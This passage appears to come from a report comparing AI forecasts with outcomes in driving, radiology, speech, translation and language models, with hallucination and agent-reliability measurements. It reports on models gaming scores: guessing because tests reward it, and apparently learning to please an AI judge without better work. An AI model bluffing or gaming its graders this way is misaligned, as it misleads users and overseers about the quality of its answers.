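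Forecasts give some warning of floods, so Waymo can avoid them while losing few rides. It can learn of some roadworks in advance, but nobody can list every set of cones on every freeway, so the only sure way to avoid freeway roadworks is to stay off freeways. Shrinking the operating domain improves reliability with little loss of service only when the developer can predict where the hard cases will be.

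### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymos stopped at junctions across the city, some long enough to block traffic, and the company suspended its service until the next day.

Waymo said afterwards that its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, as the law requires, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the software sometimes sends a confirmation request to a remote worker, and the power cut produced so many requests at once that answers came slowly. Waymo said it would give the software information about power cuts so that the cars could proceed more decisively.

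The software already had the right rule, but there were too few remote workers to answer the cars' requests for help. A few workers can serve a large fleet when cars need help one at a time, but a power cut, flood or earthquake can leave hundreds of cars needing help in the same hour. The average number of requests per mile falls as the software improves, but it is a poor guide to how many will arrive in the worst hour of the year. A blocked junction also doesn't appear in crash statistics unless somebody hits a stopped car.

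### How much of the result is due to data

Data was necessary. Waymo's software includes large neural networks that learn from recorded driving, and its researchers found that failures in simulation fell as training data, model size and computation grew together. Engineers also learn from driverless miles which situations to work on next.

Recalls give a biased picture, since they cover only the failures that remained after everything Waymo had already done. Training the networks on many examples may well have prevented most crashes involving pedestrians who step out from behind parked cars or drivers who run red lights, but nobody files a report when that happens. The recalls are good evidence that data didn't quickly solve the problems they cover, but poor evidence about the hundreds of problems that never led to a recall.

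The comparison with Tesla is the stronger reason to doubt that data was the main cause. Tesla has vastly more miles but only recently began driving without supervision. Waymo was several years ahead, but it also had an earlier start, better sensors, detailed maps, remote workers and a small operating domain. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because Waymo has not published a test of the same software with a tenth of the data or without lidar. By the four tests in this report's first section, the claim that more data would make cars driverless is partly delivered in Waymo's case. Its cars do drive themselves, but only within chosen conditions, and data was one cause among several.

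If data were the main reason for Waymo's progress, the list of conditions it excludes should shrink as its cars drive more miles. In 2026 Waymo tripled the number of cities it served, which is evidence that its software carries over well to new places. But that same year it withdrew from fast roads at risk of flooding, and then from every freeway it had been using.

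## What separated the forecasts that came true from those that did not?

The table collects the verdicts on translation, speech, radiology and driving. The third column gives the delay for each optimist's forecast and the length of time each sceptic's forecast held.

| Forecast | Outcome | Delay, or time it held | Main cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimists* | | | | |
| Dostert, 1954: machine translation in important fields in 3 to 5 years | Came by learning from text | Decades | New method | Partly delivered |
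| Newell's group, 1971: 1,000-word speech understanding by 1976 | HARPY met the target | None | Fast search of permitted sentences | Delivered |
| Brin, 2012: self-driving cars for ordinary people in 5 years | Rides in one Phoenix suburb | 2 years | Narrow operating domain | Partly delivered |
| Microsoft, 2016: human parity on telephone calls | Matched ordinary transcribers, not careful ones | No date | New networks | Partly delivered |
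| Hinton, 2016: software reads scans better than radiologists in 5 years, perhaps 10 | Ahead on some scans by 2026 | 5 years | Early models failed at new hospitals | Partly delivered, on the later date |
| Hinton, 2016: stop training radiologists | The need for them grew | Still not true | Software did only part of the job | Not delivered |
| Ford, 2016, and GM, 2017: driverless fleets by 2021 and 2019 | Both ventures closed | Never came | Owners stopped paying | Not delivered |
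| Musk, 2016: worldwide approval after about 6 billion miles | Miles passed, no approval | Over a year so far | Software still needed supervision | Not delivered |
| Musk, 2016 to 2025: five other dated promises | None kept | Years, for most | Software still needed supervision | Not delivered |
| Microsoft, 2018: human parity in news translation | Held for single sentences | No date | Test left out context | Partly delivered |
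| Musk, 2025: unsupervised driving in Texas that year | Tesla's own taxis, in small zones | Under a year | Narrow operating domain | Partly delivered |
| Musk, 2026: safe unsupervised driving needs 10 billion miles | Taxis in small zones, not customers' cars | No date | Narrow operating domain | Partly delivered for taxis, not for customers |
| *Sceptics* | | | | |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no high-quality automatic translation in the foreseeable future | Systems now outscore some professionals | About 50 years | New method | Partly delivered |
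| ALPAC, 1966: no useful machine translation in immediate prospect | None came for years | As long as claimed | Hand-written rules fell short | Delivered |
| Moore, 2003: recordings alone will not bring human accuracy | True of the old method | Until the method changed | Flat learning curve | Delivered |
| Scharenborg, 2007: more recordings will not even come close | They did, with a new method | Until the method changed | New method | Partly delivered |
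| Baidu, 2015: generic recognisers have little room left on clean speech | Whisper halved the error | 7 years | More varied recordings | Not delivered |
| Marcus, 2016: learned systems will keep failing in rare driving situations | Some failures persist, but cars drive alone | Holds in part | Better software, narrow domain | Partly delivered |
| Hannun, 2017: data alone will not fix accents | Errors halved, gap remains | Holds in part | Broader recordings | Partly delivered |
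| Brooks, 2018: no free-choice robotaxi in a major city before 2032 | San Francisco had one by about 2024 | 6 years | Waymo's sensors, maps and software | Not delivered |
| Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018: people keep several roles in imaging | True so far | 8 years so far | Limits of software, and law | Delivered so far |
| Gans, 2025: AI is far from diagnosing without a prompt | RADAR checks for 146 findings at once | 1 year | New method | Partly delivered |

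Only one optimistic forecast, from Newell's group, came fully true, and the group had said nothing about data. No forecast that more data would remove the hard cases passed all four tests. Three of the ten sceptical forecasts were fully right, but that doesn't show sceptics are better forecasters, because "not soon" is a safer prediction. Musk made eight of the optimists' 17 promises, so their record depends largely on his.

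Optimists mostly got the date or the conditions wrong. The sceptics Bar-Hillel, Scharenborg and Gans described the methods of their day fairly well, but a new method then did much of what they had doubted.

### How costly a failure is

The simplest explanation is that some uses need higher reliability than others. A professional transcript can have 6% of its words wrong, while a human driver makes a mistake about once in 400,000 miles. This explanation predicts fairly well the order in which software succeeded, with transcription and casual translation first and driving last. It fits radiology badly, because pairs of radiologists in the Swedish screening trial caught 73.8% of the cancers. Software could match them by catching less than 90%, yet it still took most of a decade to do so. The explanation also doesn't account for Waymo being years ahead of Tesla, since both need the same reliability.

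A system can be less reliable if a person can easily notice and repair its errors. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this to explain why AI coding assistants spread despite imperfect reliability. A programmer reviews the code before it takes effect, whereas nobody checks an unattended customer-service agent. Dictation errors are also easy to catch, because the speaker sees the wrong word on the screen. But checking a scan can take nearly as long as reading it, and a Tesla driver may have only a second to react.

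Translation is the awkward case for this explanation. People who read a foreign web page through a translation system usually cannot notice its errors, yet this is one of the most common uses of AI. They accept it because a wrong sentence on a web page rarely harms them. The explanation therefore works better if it concerns the harm from uncaught errors, which depends on how often the system fails, how often somebody notices, and how much harm the remaining errors do.

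### Rare examples and narrow conditions

Developers can sometimes create examples of the rare cases themselves. Speech researchers can easily mix noise into clean recordings, and noisy read speech was one of the hard cases that systems learned to handle. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare driving with chess in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. But that loop took over two decades, because safety limited how much further each version could go than the last.

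The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) replies that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took so long because current systems learn little from each hour, and future ones may learn more. This is a fair argument against treating two decades as a fixed requirement, though a teenager also has sixteen years of experience seeing and moving through the world. It does not support the forecasts based on miles driven, because if the bottleneck is how much a system learns per mile, the forecaster has to predict a better method.

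Tesla fits this explanation worst. No other company in these four fields has a better system for finding rare events, yet Waymo launched driverless service years earlier with far fewer miles.

Waymo and almost everyone else who removed the human check in driving or medicine did so partly by limiting the conditions or cases their systems handle. According to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, the US regulator has cleared over 700 radiology models, and a few products can work without a physician reading the image. IDx-DR looks for a single eye disease in retinal photographs of patients known to have diabetes. Oxipit's ChestLink reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence.

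Narrowing the task explains little about translation or speech, where the systems that got ahead, such as Gemini and Whisper, had trained on broader data. Even in driving, narrowing limits the service, as when unpredictable roadworks led Waymo to stop driving on freeways.

### Misleading tests and new methods

Several forecasters relied on a test that was easier than the real work. Microsoft's two parity claims and the early chest X-ray results all looked weaker under other test conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example, a tool from the medical records company Epic meant to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal testing but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the tool was partly detecting that the doctor had spotted the sepsis.

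Medicine still has few realistic tests. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Hype and Fear in Medical AI* (Rudzicz, 2026) cites a count of 4,609 papers on language models in clinical medicine between January 2022 and September 2025, of which 19 were prospective randomised trials. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) warns that many "superhuman" results come from narrow benchmarks. But many driving forecasts failed without relying on flattering tests, including those of Ford, GM and Musk, who gave dates without citing any benchmark.

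New methods have a better record. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, distinguish progress by grind, meaning hard work and money, from progress that needs an insight. People forecast grind fairly well, but nobody knows how to forecast an insight. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. They noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will settle such a major problem.

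A forecast that a system needs 10 billion miles assumes that only grind remains, meaning work that takes more effort but no new insight. Armstrong and Sotala would accept the forecast only if the forecaster had first shown this. Musk did not, and neither did Hinton when he said that deep learning would get more experience. Moore at least tested the assumption against a measured learning curve.

Every field in the table improved after a change of method. This is weak evidence that the new methods caused the improvements, because researchers publish new methods all the time and one can always be found shortly before an improvement. The most useful check is Tesla, which replaced its highway rules with a neural network in 2024. Its customers' cars still need a supervising driver two years later, so a new method isn't enough.

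### Law and money

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety and commercial success went together in self-driving. Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell a self-driving unit with a notoriously lax safety culture. Four companies are a small sample for a causal claim, but Cruise's case supports it.

The law matters most in radiology. Some health system leaders say software could already take over large portions of the work if regulations allowed it. Rishi Seth, a radiologist at the software company Rad AI, argues in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk* that this would be premature because the software does not yet replicate a doctor's judgement. His employer sells software to radiologists, so he has a financial interest in the answer, as do executives who want a smaller wage bill.

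Law and money are poor explanations for why Tesla's taxis operate only in small zones, even in states with few restrictions. They also can't explain why early pneumonia software failed in Indiana.

### Capability right, deployment wrong?

Many people instead think that forecasters mostly judged the technology correctly but misjudged how quickly people would use it. Their best evidence is radiology. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor give another example in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described what 2026 would look like. His technical predictions proved "eerily accurate", but his social predictions mostly got the direction of change wrong, as he has conceded.

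Narayanan and Kapoor also have a theory of why this happens. They separate inventing a method, building products with it, individuals deciding to adopt those products, and use spreading through society, and they expect each step to have its own speed limit. Their historical model is electricity, which did little for factories for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners rebuilt them around production lines.

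The table supports only part of this. Hinton's claim about reading scans was a capability forecast, and it missed its first date. Dostert was wrong about capability by decades, and Musk's repeated misses concern what the car can do. Brooks underestimated capability. Deployment forecasts can also be too cautious. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people forecast the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI for the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

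The AI Futures Project argues that adoption is slow only when it has to go through institutions. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for predicting sepsis, it writes, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and nobody had to approve a budget or train staff. This is a good objection to any general rule that deployment lags. But a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision and can catch the chatbot's errors.

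Much of the disagreement comes from the word "capability". If it means that a system can do the task on a good day, self-driving cars were capable by about 2014, when Karpathy took his perfect drive around Palo Alto. But the work since then has not just been deployment. It has largely gone into making the cars handle rare situations, which is a technical problem. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this confusion by describing a "capability-reliability gap" and treating adoption as a further step. Even a critical reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), accepts that the gap exists and that adoption is slow. It objects mainly to using these points to play down AI's eventual impact, a larger question that evidence from four fields cannot settle.

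The popular reading fits radiology since about 2021 quite well but fits driving badly. A better reading is that forecasters were often right about what a system would eventually do in a demonstration, but usually expected reliable performance too early.

### Fields that nobody argued about

Five systems in four fields is a small sample, and these systems are famous partly because the forecasts about them were wrong. If hospitals had stopped hiring radiologists in 2021, Hinton's remark would be one correct prediction among many. There are few quotations about hard cases that were solved without much notice.

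Reading handwritten addresses is one task where machines came to need much less human help. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories trained a neural network on about 7,300 digits from US mail. It misread 5% of new digits, but only 1% of the rest when the 12% with the least certain readings were set aside. The US Postal Service did something similar with whole addresses. Machines sorted the envelopes they could read and sent pictures of the others to clerks, who typed in the address. The service had 55 centres for these clerks in the late 1990s and one by the end of 2013. A wrong guess delayed a letter, but the machines could catch some errors by checking that the street and house number matched the postcode in a directory.

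Protein structure prediction improved much more suddenly. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and since 1994 researchers have competed every two years to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. On the hardest proteins, the best team's typical score was about 40 out of 100 or lower for a decade. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had accumulated over half a century. The data had grown steadily while scores were flat, and scores jumped when a new method could make better use of it.

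Anyone who had extended the curve in 2016 would have sided with the sceptics and been proved wrong within four years. AlphaFold's result also held up in use, probably because the contest closely resembled the real task and because the system marks the parts of a structure where its prediction is likely to be unreliable. It still does poorly on proteins without a fixed shape.

Both fields are known successes, so adding them offsets one bias with the opposite one. Studies that collect forecasts systematically are a fairer check.

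### How AI forecasts do in general

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 predictions, made since 1950, of when AI would match human abilities. The predictions disagreed widely, most commonly giving a date 15 to 25 years ahead. The 15 that had already failed looked much like the rest. Their best-known finding, that experts' predictions are indistinguishable from other people's, rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date rather than whether the forecaster was an expert. Brooks appears on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accept the correction, and most groups still show a preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead after it is made.

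Armstrong and Sotala also drew on research into when experts judge well, and prompt feedback was one of the most important conditions. That may be why speech has the most precise forecasts in the table. Speech researchers scored their systems on shared public tests, so Moore had a curve to extend and Newell's group could set a measurable target. But feedback on a forecast takes years, even for someone as diligent as Brooks.

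Recent studies of short-range forecasts found that people underestimated AI progress, the opposite of Musk's and Hinton's error. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people for predictions about AI and other risks. Some were experts in the subject and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated progress on three other AI tests. Forecasters in two contests run by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt made the same error, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

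These people were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't simply gloomy about technology. Individual forecasters could not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though many of the questions were about quantities that change slowly.

One-year forecasts have done better. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecast was that the best system would score 40% on a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. Forecasts for three other tests were fairly close, but those for a cybersecurity test were 20 points too low. Most participants were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, so their accuracy in 2025 may have been luck.

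Benchmark forecasts can prove too low while driving forecasts prove too high, because driving leaves less room for error and is harder to practise. A benchmark score rises when a system gets more questions right, and a wrong answer harms nobody. In mathematics, a computer can often check the answer, so a model can practise millions of times without supervision. Whether cars can run without a driver depends on the failures that remain, and practice on real roads is slow and dangerous.

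### Which explanations survive

The best-supported explanation is that hard cases yield when a new method learns more from the same data. This fits translation, speech and abdominal scans, and protein structure is the clearest example. But it explains past progress much better than it predicts future progress.

The harm an uncaught error can do best explains when people stop checking the system. It explains why they stopped checking web translation, dictation and machine-read addresses on envelopes sooner than driving. I put slightly less weight on whether the system worked in a narrow domain, which was nearly essential for unsupervised driving and medicine but irrelevant or harmful elsewhere.

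The other explanations are weaker. Being able to collect or simulate rare cases clearly helps, but Tesla's record shows it is not enough. Unrealistic tests explain why people announced success too early, but do little to explain why real success took so long. Law and money mainly affect jobs and which companies survive. This ranking is a judgement based on about two dozen forecasts and seven fields at most. Several of the explanations usually predict the same outcome in these fields, so a few well-chosen new cases could change the ranking.

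## Are the remaining failures of frontier language models shrinking with scale?

Large language models (LLMs) have attracted the same kind of forecast as self-driving cars and radiology software. Their best-known failure is hallucination, in which a model makes up something plausible, such as the title of a book nobody wrote. In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, wrote on Twitter that "LLM hallucinations will be largely eliminated by 2025". The same month a professor in New Delhi asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about recipes with invented ingredients. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman expected to get the problem "to a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years" and thought people would have stopped talking about it by then. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year* (2024) reported a similar forecast from a former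 Google researcher.

Sceptics were just as definite. In the 2023 Fortune article, the linguist Emily Bender said "This isn't fixable", because the problem was "inherent in the mismatch between the technology and the proposed use cases". Scientific American ran the headline "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating" in 2024. Traders in the play-money market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* at one point put the chance at 8%.

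Suleyman and Altman did not say in these remarks that data would bring the change, so the test of whether data caused it does not apply to their predictions. The dates they gave have passed, and there are now good measurements of the failure they were discussing.

### What the guessing rate measures

The most useful measurements come from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. For *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent write 6,000 short factual questions from authoritative sources, in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and remove the ambiguous and easy ones. The model being tested has no web access and is told that declining is better than being wrong, so it should answer only if it is confident.

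A second model then marks each answer as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, where 24.8 is right, 25 is partly right and 28.0 is wrong. Two figures follow from the marks:

accuracy = right / all questions

guessing rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis calls the second figure the hallucination rate. It excludes every question the model got right, so it measures what a model does when it lacks the answer, not how often it is wrong overall. In autumn 2026 it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). It was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

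The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Readers can work out the rest from that score and either of the other two figures.

| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

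Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but it gave nearly five times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. A model with a low guessing rate can still make many errors. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model from 2025, guessed on only 26% of the questions it couldn't answer, but because it answered just 16% of all questions correctly, it was wrong on about 22% of them. Fable 5.1 was wrong on the same share of a harder version of the test. In an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest guessing rate, 1%.

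None of these figures estimates how often an ordinary answer is wrong, because the tests ask questions that only an expert could answer and the models cannot look anything up. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed, according to Fortune (2026). Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model. Both rates could be accurate if they cover different questions and divide by different totals.

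In November 2025 the two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each got 39% of the questions right. Grok 4 guessed on 64% of the rest and GPT-5 on 81%. Only 3 of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Suleyman's forecast that these errors would be "largely eliminated" did not come true, even allowing for the difficulty of the questions.

Altman's forecast is harder to score because he gave no number for "a much, much better place". He also predicted that people would no longer be discussing the problem after two years, which was wrong. When the two years ran out in mid-2025, he was still discussing it himself, and said that ChatGPT "should be the tech that you don't trust that much", according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes shocking claims* (2025).

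Bender's forecast has partly come true. Leading models still invent answers, as she expected, but Argon's 4% is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can fix this fault.

### Facts that appear once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by an OpenAI group and a Georgia Tech professor, offers an explanation of where the guessing comes from. It starts with the base model, the system after the first stage of training, when it has learned only to predict text.

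Suppose the training text contains N statements of people's birthdays. A person who appears in exactly one of them is a singleton. A new statement relates to the training text in much the same way as each old statement relates to the others. The share of the N statements that are about singletons is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next statement will be about somebody whose birthday isn't in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing.

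If 20% of the birthday statements are singletons, about 20% of further birthday questions will concern strangers. Text about birthdays contains dates and seldom contains "I don't know", so a base model that imitates it will supply a date. Its chance of hitting the right one is 1 in 365. Kalai and colleagues prove that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton share - 2/W - (35 + 6 ln N)/√N - δ

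Here W is the number of possible wrong answers, 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text, and the usual training method pushes it towards zero. With a singleton share of 20% and δ at zero, the floor is about 19% for a billion training statements but under 8% for a million, where the correction terms are still large. They also show that some learner can achieve an error rate close to the singleton share, so with a lot of data the floor is nearly exact.

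The second half of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by their scores on public tests. Of the 10 popular tests they examined, 9 give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with even a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores more on average than declining to answer. A model that always guesses when unsure will therefore tend to outscore an otherwise identical model that never guesses.

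One proposal is to tell the model how confident it must be to answer. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 - t). For a model that is right with probability p, the expected score for answering is p - (1 - p) × t/(1 - t), which is above zero only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. The net score in AA-Omniscience subtracts 1 point per wrong answer, which corresponds to t = 0.5. Under that scoring, a model should answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong, so the ideal guessing rate isn't zero.

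### What this implies about data

Additional text can teach a model a fact by repeating it, but it also introduces people the earlier text didn't mention. The share of singletons, facts that appear only once, therefore falls slowly. In the earlier calculation of unseen cases, with s = 1.5, cutting that share to a tenth would take 1,000 times as much text. Larger models do know more. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), accuracy tended to rise with size among models whose size is public. However, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B beat larger models on the net score because it guessed less.

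Teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer requires no new facts, and models' guessing has recently changed much more than their knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol guessed on 92% of the questions it couldn't answer and GPT-6 Astra on 51%, while accuracy rose by 4 points. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed on 88% in late 2025. Less than a year later, Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%. The labs don't publish what they changed, but extra text is unlikely to explain drops this large.

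The guessing rate has also risen at least once, from 51% for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The two figures come from different versions of the test, since Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. That probably affects the comparison only a little, because the guessing rate excludes questions a model gets right.

The theory has limits, several of which Kalai and colleagues point out. The floor applies to base models. A system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums on a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would have limited use. The singleton result also covers only facts without a pattern, and counting letters follows a rule. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by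 letter and got 1. A better method fixed that error, probably without much new text.

*Innovation* (2026) identifies a different weakness in the 2024 theory by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which this one builds. That theory counts as fact whatever the source of the training text contains. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating if it produced a true statement that Wikipedia lacks, so the result is not strictly about truth. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors, but it assumes that the training text has no errors. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the text would only raise the error rate. Suzuki, in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accepts that hallucination is unavoidable in theory but denies that this explains the hallucinations of actual models.

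Studies have found that web search reduces hallucination, but a model that has learned from ordinary tests still gains by guessing when a search finds nothing.

There is some support for the claim that tests are to blame for hallucinations. Artificial Analysis includes AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, among the nine tests in its main ranking of models. When Google returned to the top three labs in that ranking, its gains came partly from fewer hallucinations, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Labs may have begun to train for tests that penalise wrong answers, though the timing alone does not prove it.

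### Agents that succeed once and fail the next time

An agent is a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a booking system. To find out whether agents are becoming dependable as well as more capable, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing, handling files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. They kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

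They ran every task five times and scored its consistency as (2p - 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. The score is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 when it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 when it succeeds three times in five. To measure robustness, they repeated the tasks with reworded instructions, with a 20% chance of faults in the tools, or with changed data formats, and divided the new accuracy by the original.

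Agents' accuracy rose steadily over 24 months. Their overall reliability score, which averages consistency, robustness and how well an agent predicts its own success, rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is evidence that scale alone does not bring reliability.

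Newer agents committed fewer rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount. Newer models were also better calibrated, so when they stated 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. On GAIA, however, they got no better at predicting which tasks they would fail, which an agent needs to do to hand the right cases to a person.

Failures can become less frequent while consistency stays flat. An agent that improves from one success in five on every task to four in five keeps a consistency of 0.36, although its failures have fallen by three quarters. The remaining failures are no easier to anticipate, however. With four successes in five, the chance that five customers with the same request all get the right result is only 33%.

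Some people object that reliability will improve on its own as capability grows, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent. Rabanser and colleagues agree that a perfect agent would be consistent but note that no current model is near perfect. Their study covers only two sets of tasks, with one agent setup for each, and uses a language model to judge rule-breaking. It also predates the models released in autumn 2026, which had improved a great deal on other measures.

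### Freelance projects, mathematics and Epoch's own work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

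The success rate rose more than sixteenfold, but the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, about a fifth of a nine (a nine is a tenfold reduction in failures). Someone who wants a first draft of a project gains a lot, while a client who plans to accept the work unseen would still get a failed project more than half the time.

Progress in mathematics has been even faster. An unreleased OpenAI model solved or made progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). In December 2026 an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026) in Matemáticas y sus fronteras. The same month an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional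 Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Epoch AI found much weaker performance when it gave six recent models tasks from its own work and had staff grade the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reports that no model met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

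This is one employer's standard on a small set of tasks, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. An average of 82% with no passes is possible because one mistake can fail a whole research report, as it could a whole sentence in IBM's speech tests. A report also has many more places to go wrong than a sentence.

### Tasks with a check and tasks without one

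In mathematics and much of programming, unlike in research reports, a program can check whether an answer is right. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, and automated tests run a piece of code and compare its output with the expected one. Developers can have a model attempt a problem many times, check the attempts with such a program, and train the model towards those that passed. They can then generate harder problems and repeat the process, so the supply of practice data depends on computing power rather than on what people have written. AlphaZero taught itself chess through the same loop.

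An automatic check is just as valuable after training. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 99% chance of at least one success in 44 attempts, and the checker will find it. Without a checker, a person would have to read 44 plausible answers, most of them wrong. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), and had nothing to report on roughly nine in ten. Those failures used only computing time. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) found that about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI withdrew three papers over a sign error.

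When no program can judge the work, developers must pay people to do it or use another model. People are slow, and a model trained against an AI judge may learn to get high scores without doing better work. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks this has happened to GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds can solve extremely hard problems but is poor at working out what the user wanted. 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese report, collects similar complaints from developers on the model's first day. These are impressions, but they are consistent with Epoch's finding that two models with nearly equal benchmark scores were 17 points apart on work that people graded.

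The Remote Labor Index is the main evidence against overstating the difference between tasks with and without automatic checks. Most freelance projects have no automatic check, yet scores on the index rose sixteenfold in about a year. Skills that models learn on checkable tasks, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, probably carry over to other work.

Factual recall is an exception of the opposite kind. It is easy to check in training, because a program can compare a birthday with a reference list. But practising one person's birthday teaches a model nothing about another's, though it can teach the model when to decline to answer.

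### How language models compare with the four earlier fields

Whisper's invented sentences are the closest precedent for hallucination in language models. Training on recordings without speech reduced them but also made Whisper miss more words. Similarly, a language model that declines more often can withhold answers it would have gotten right, although GPT-6 Astra became more accurate while guessing less.

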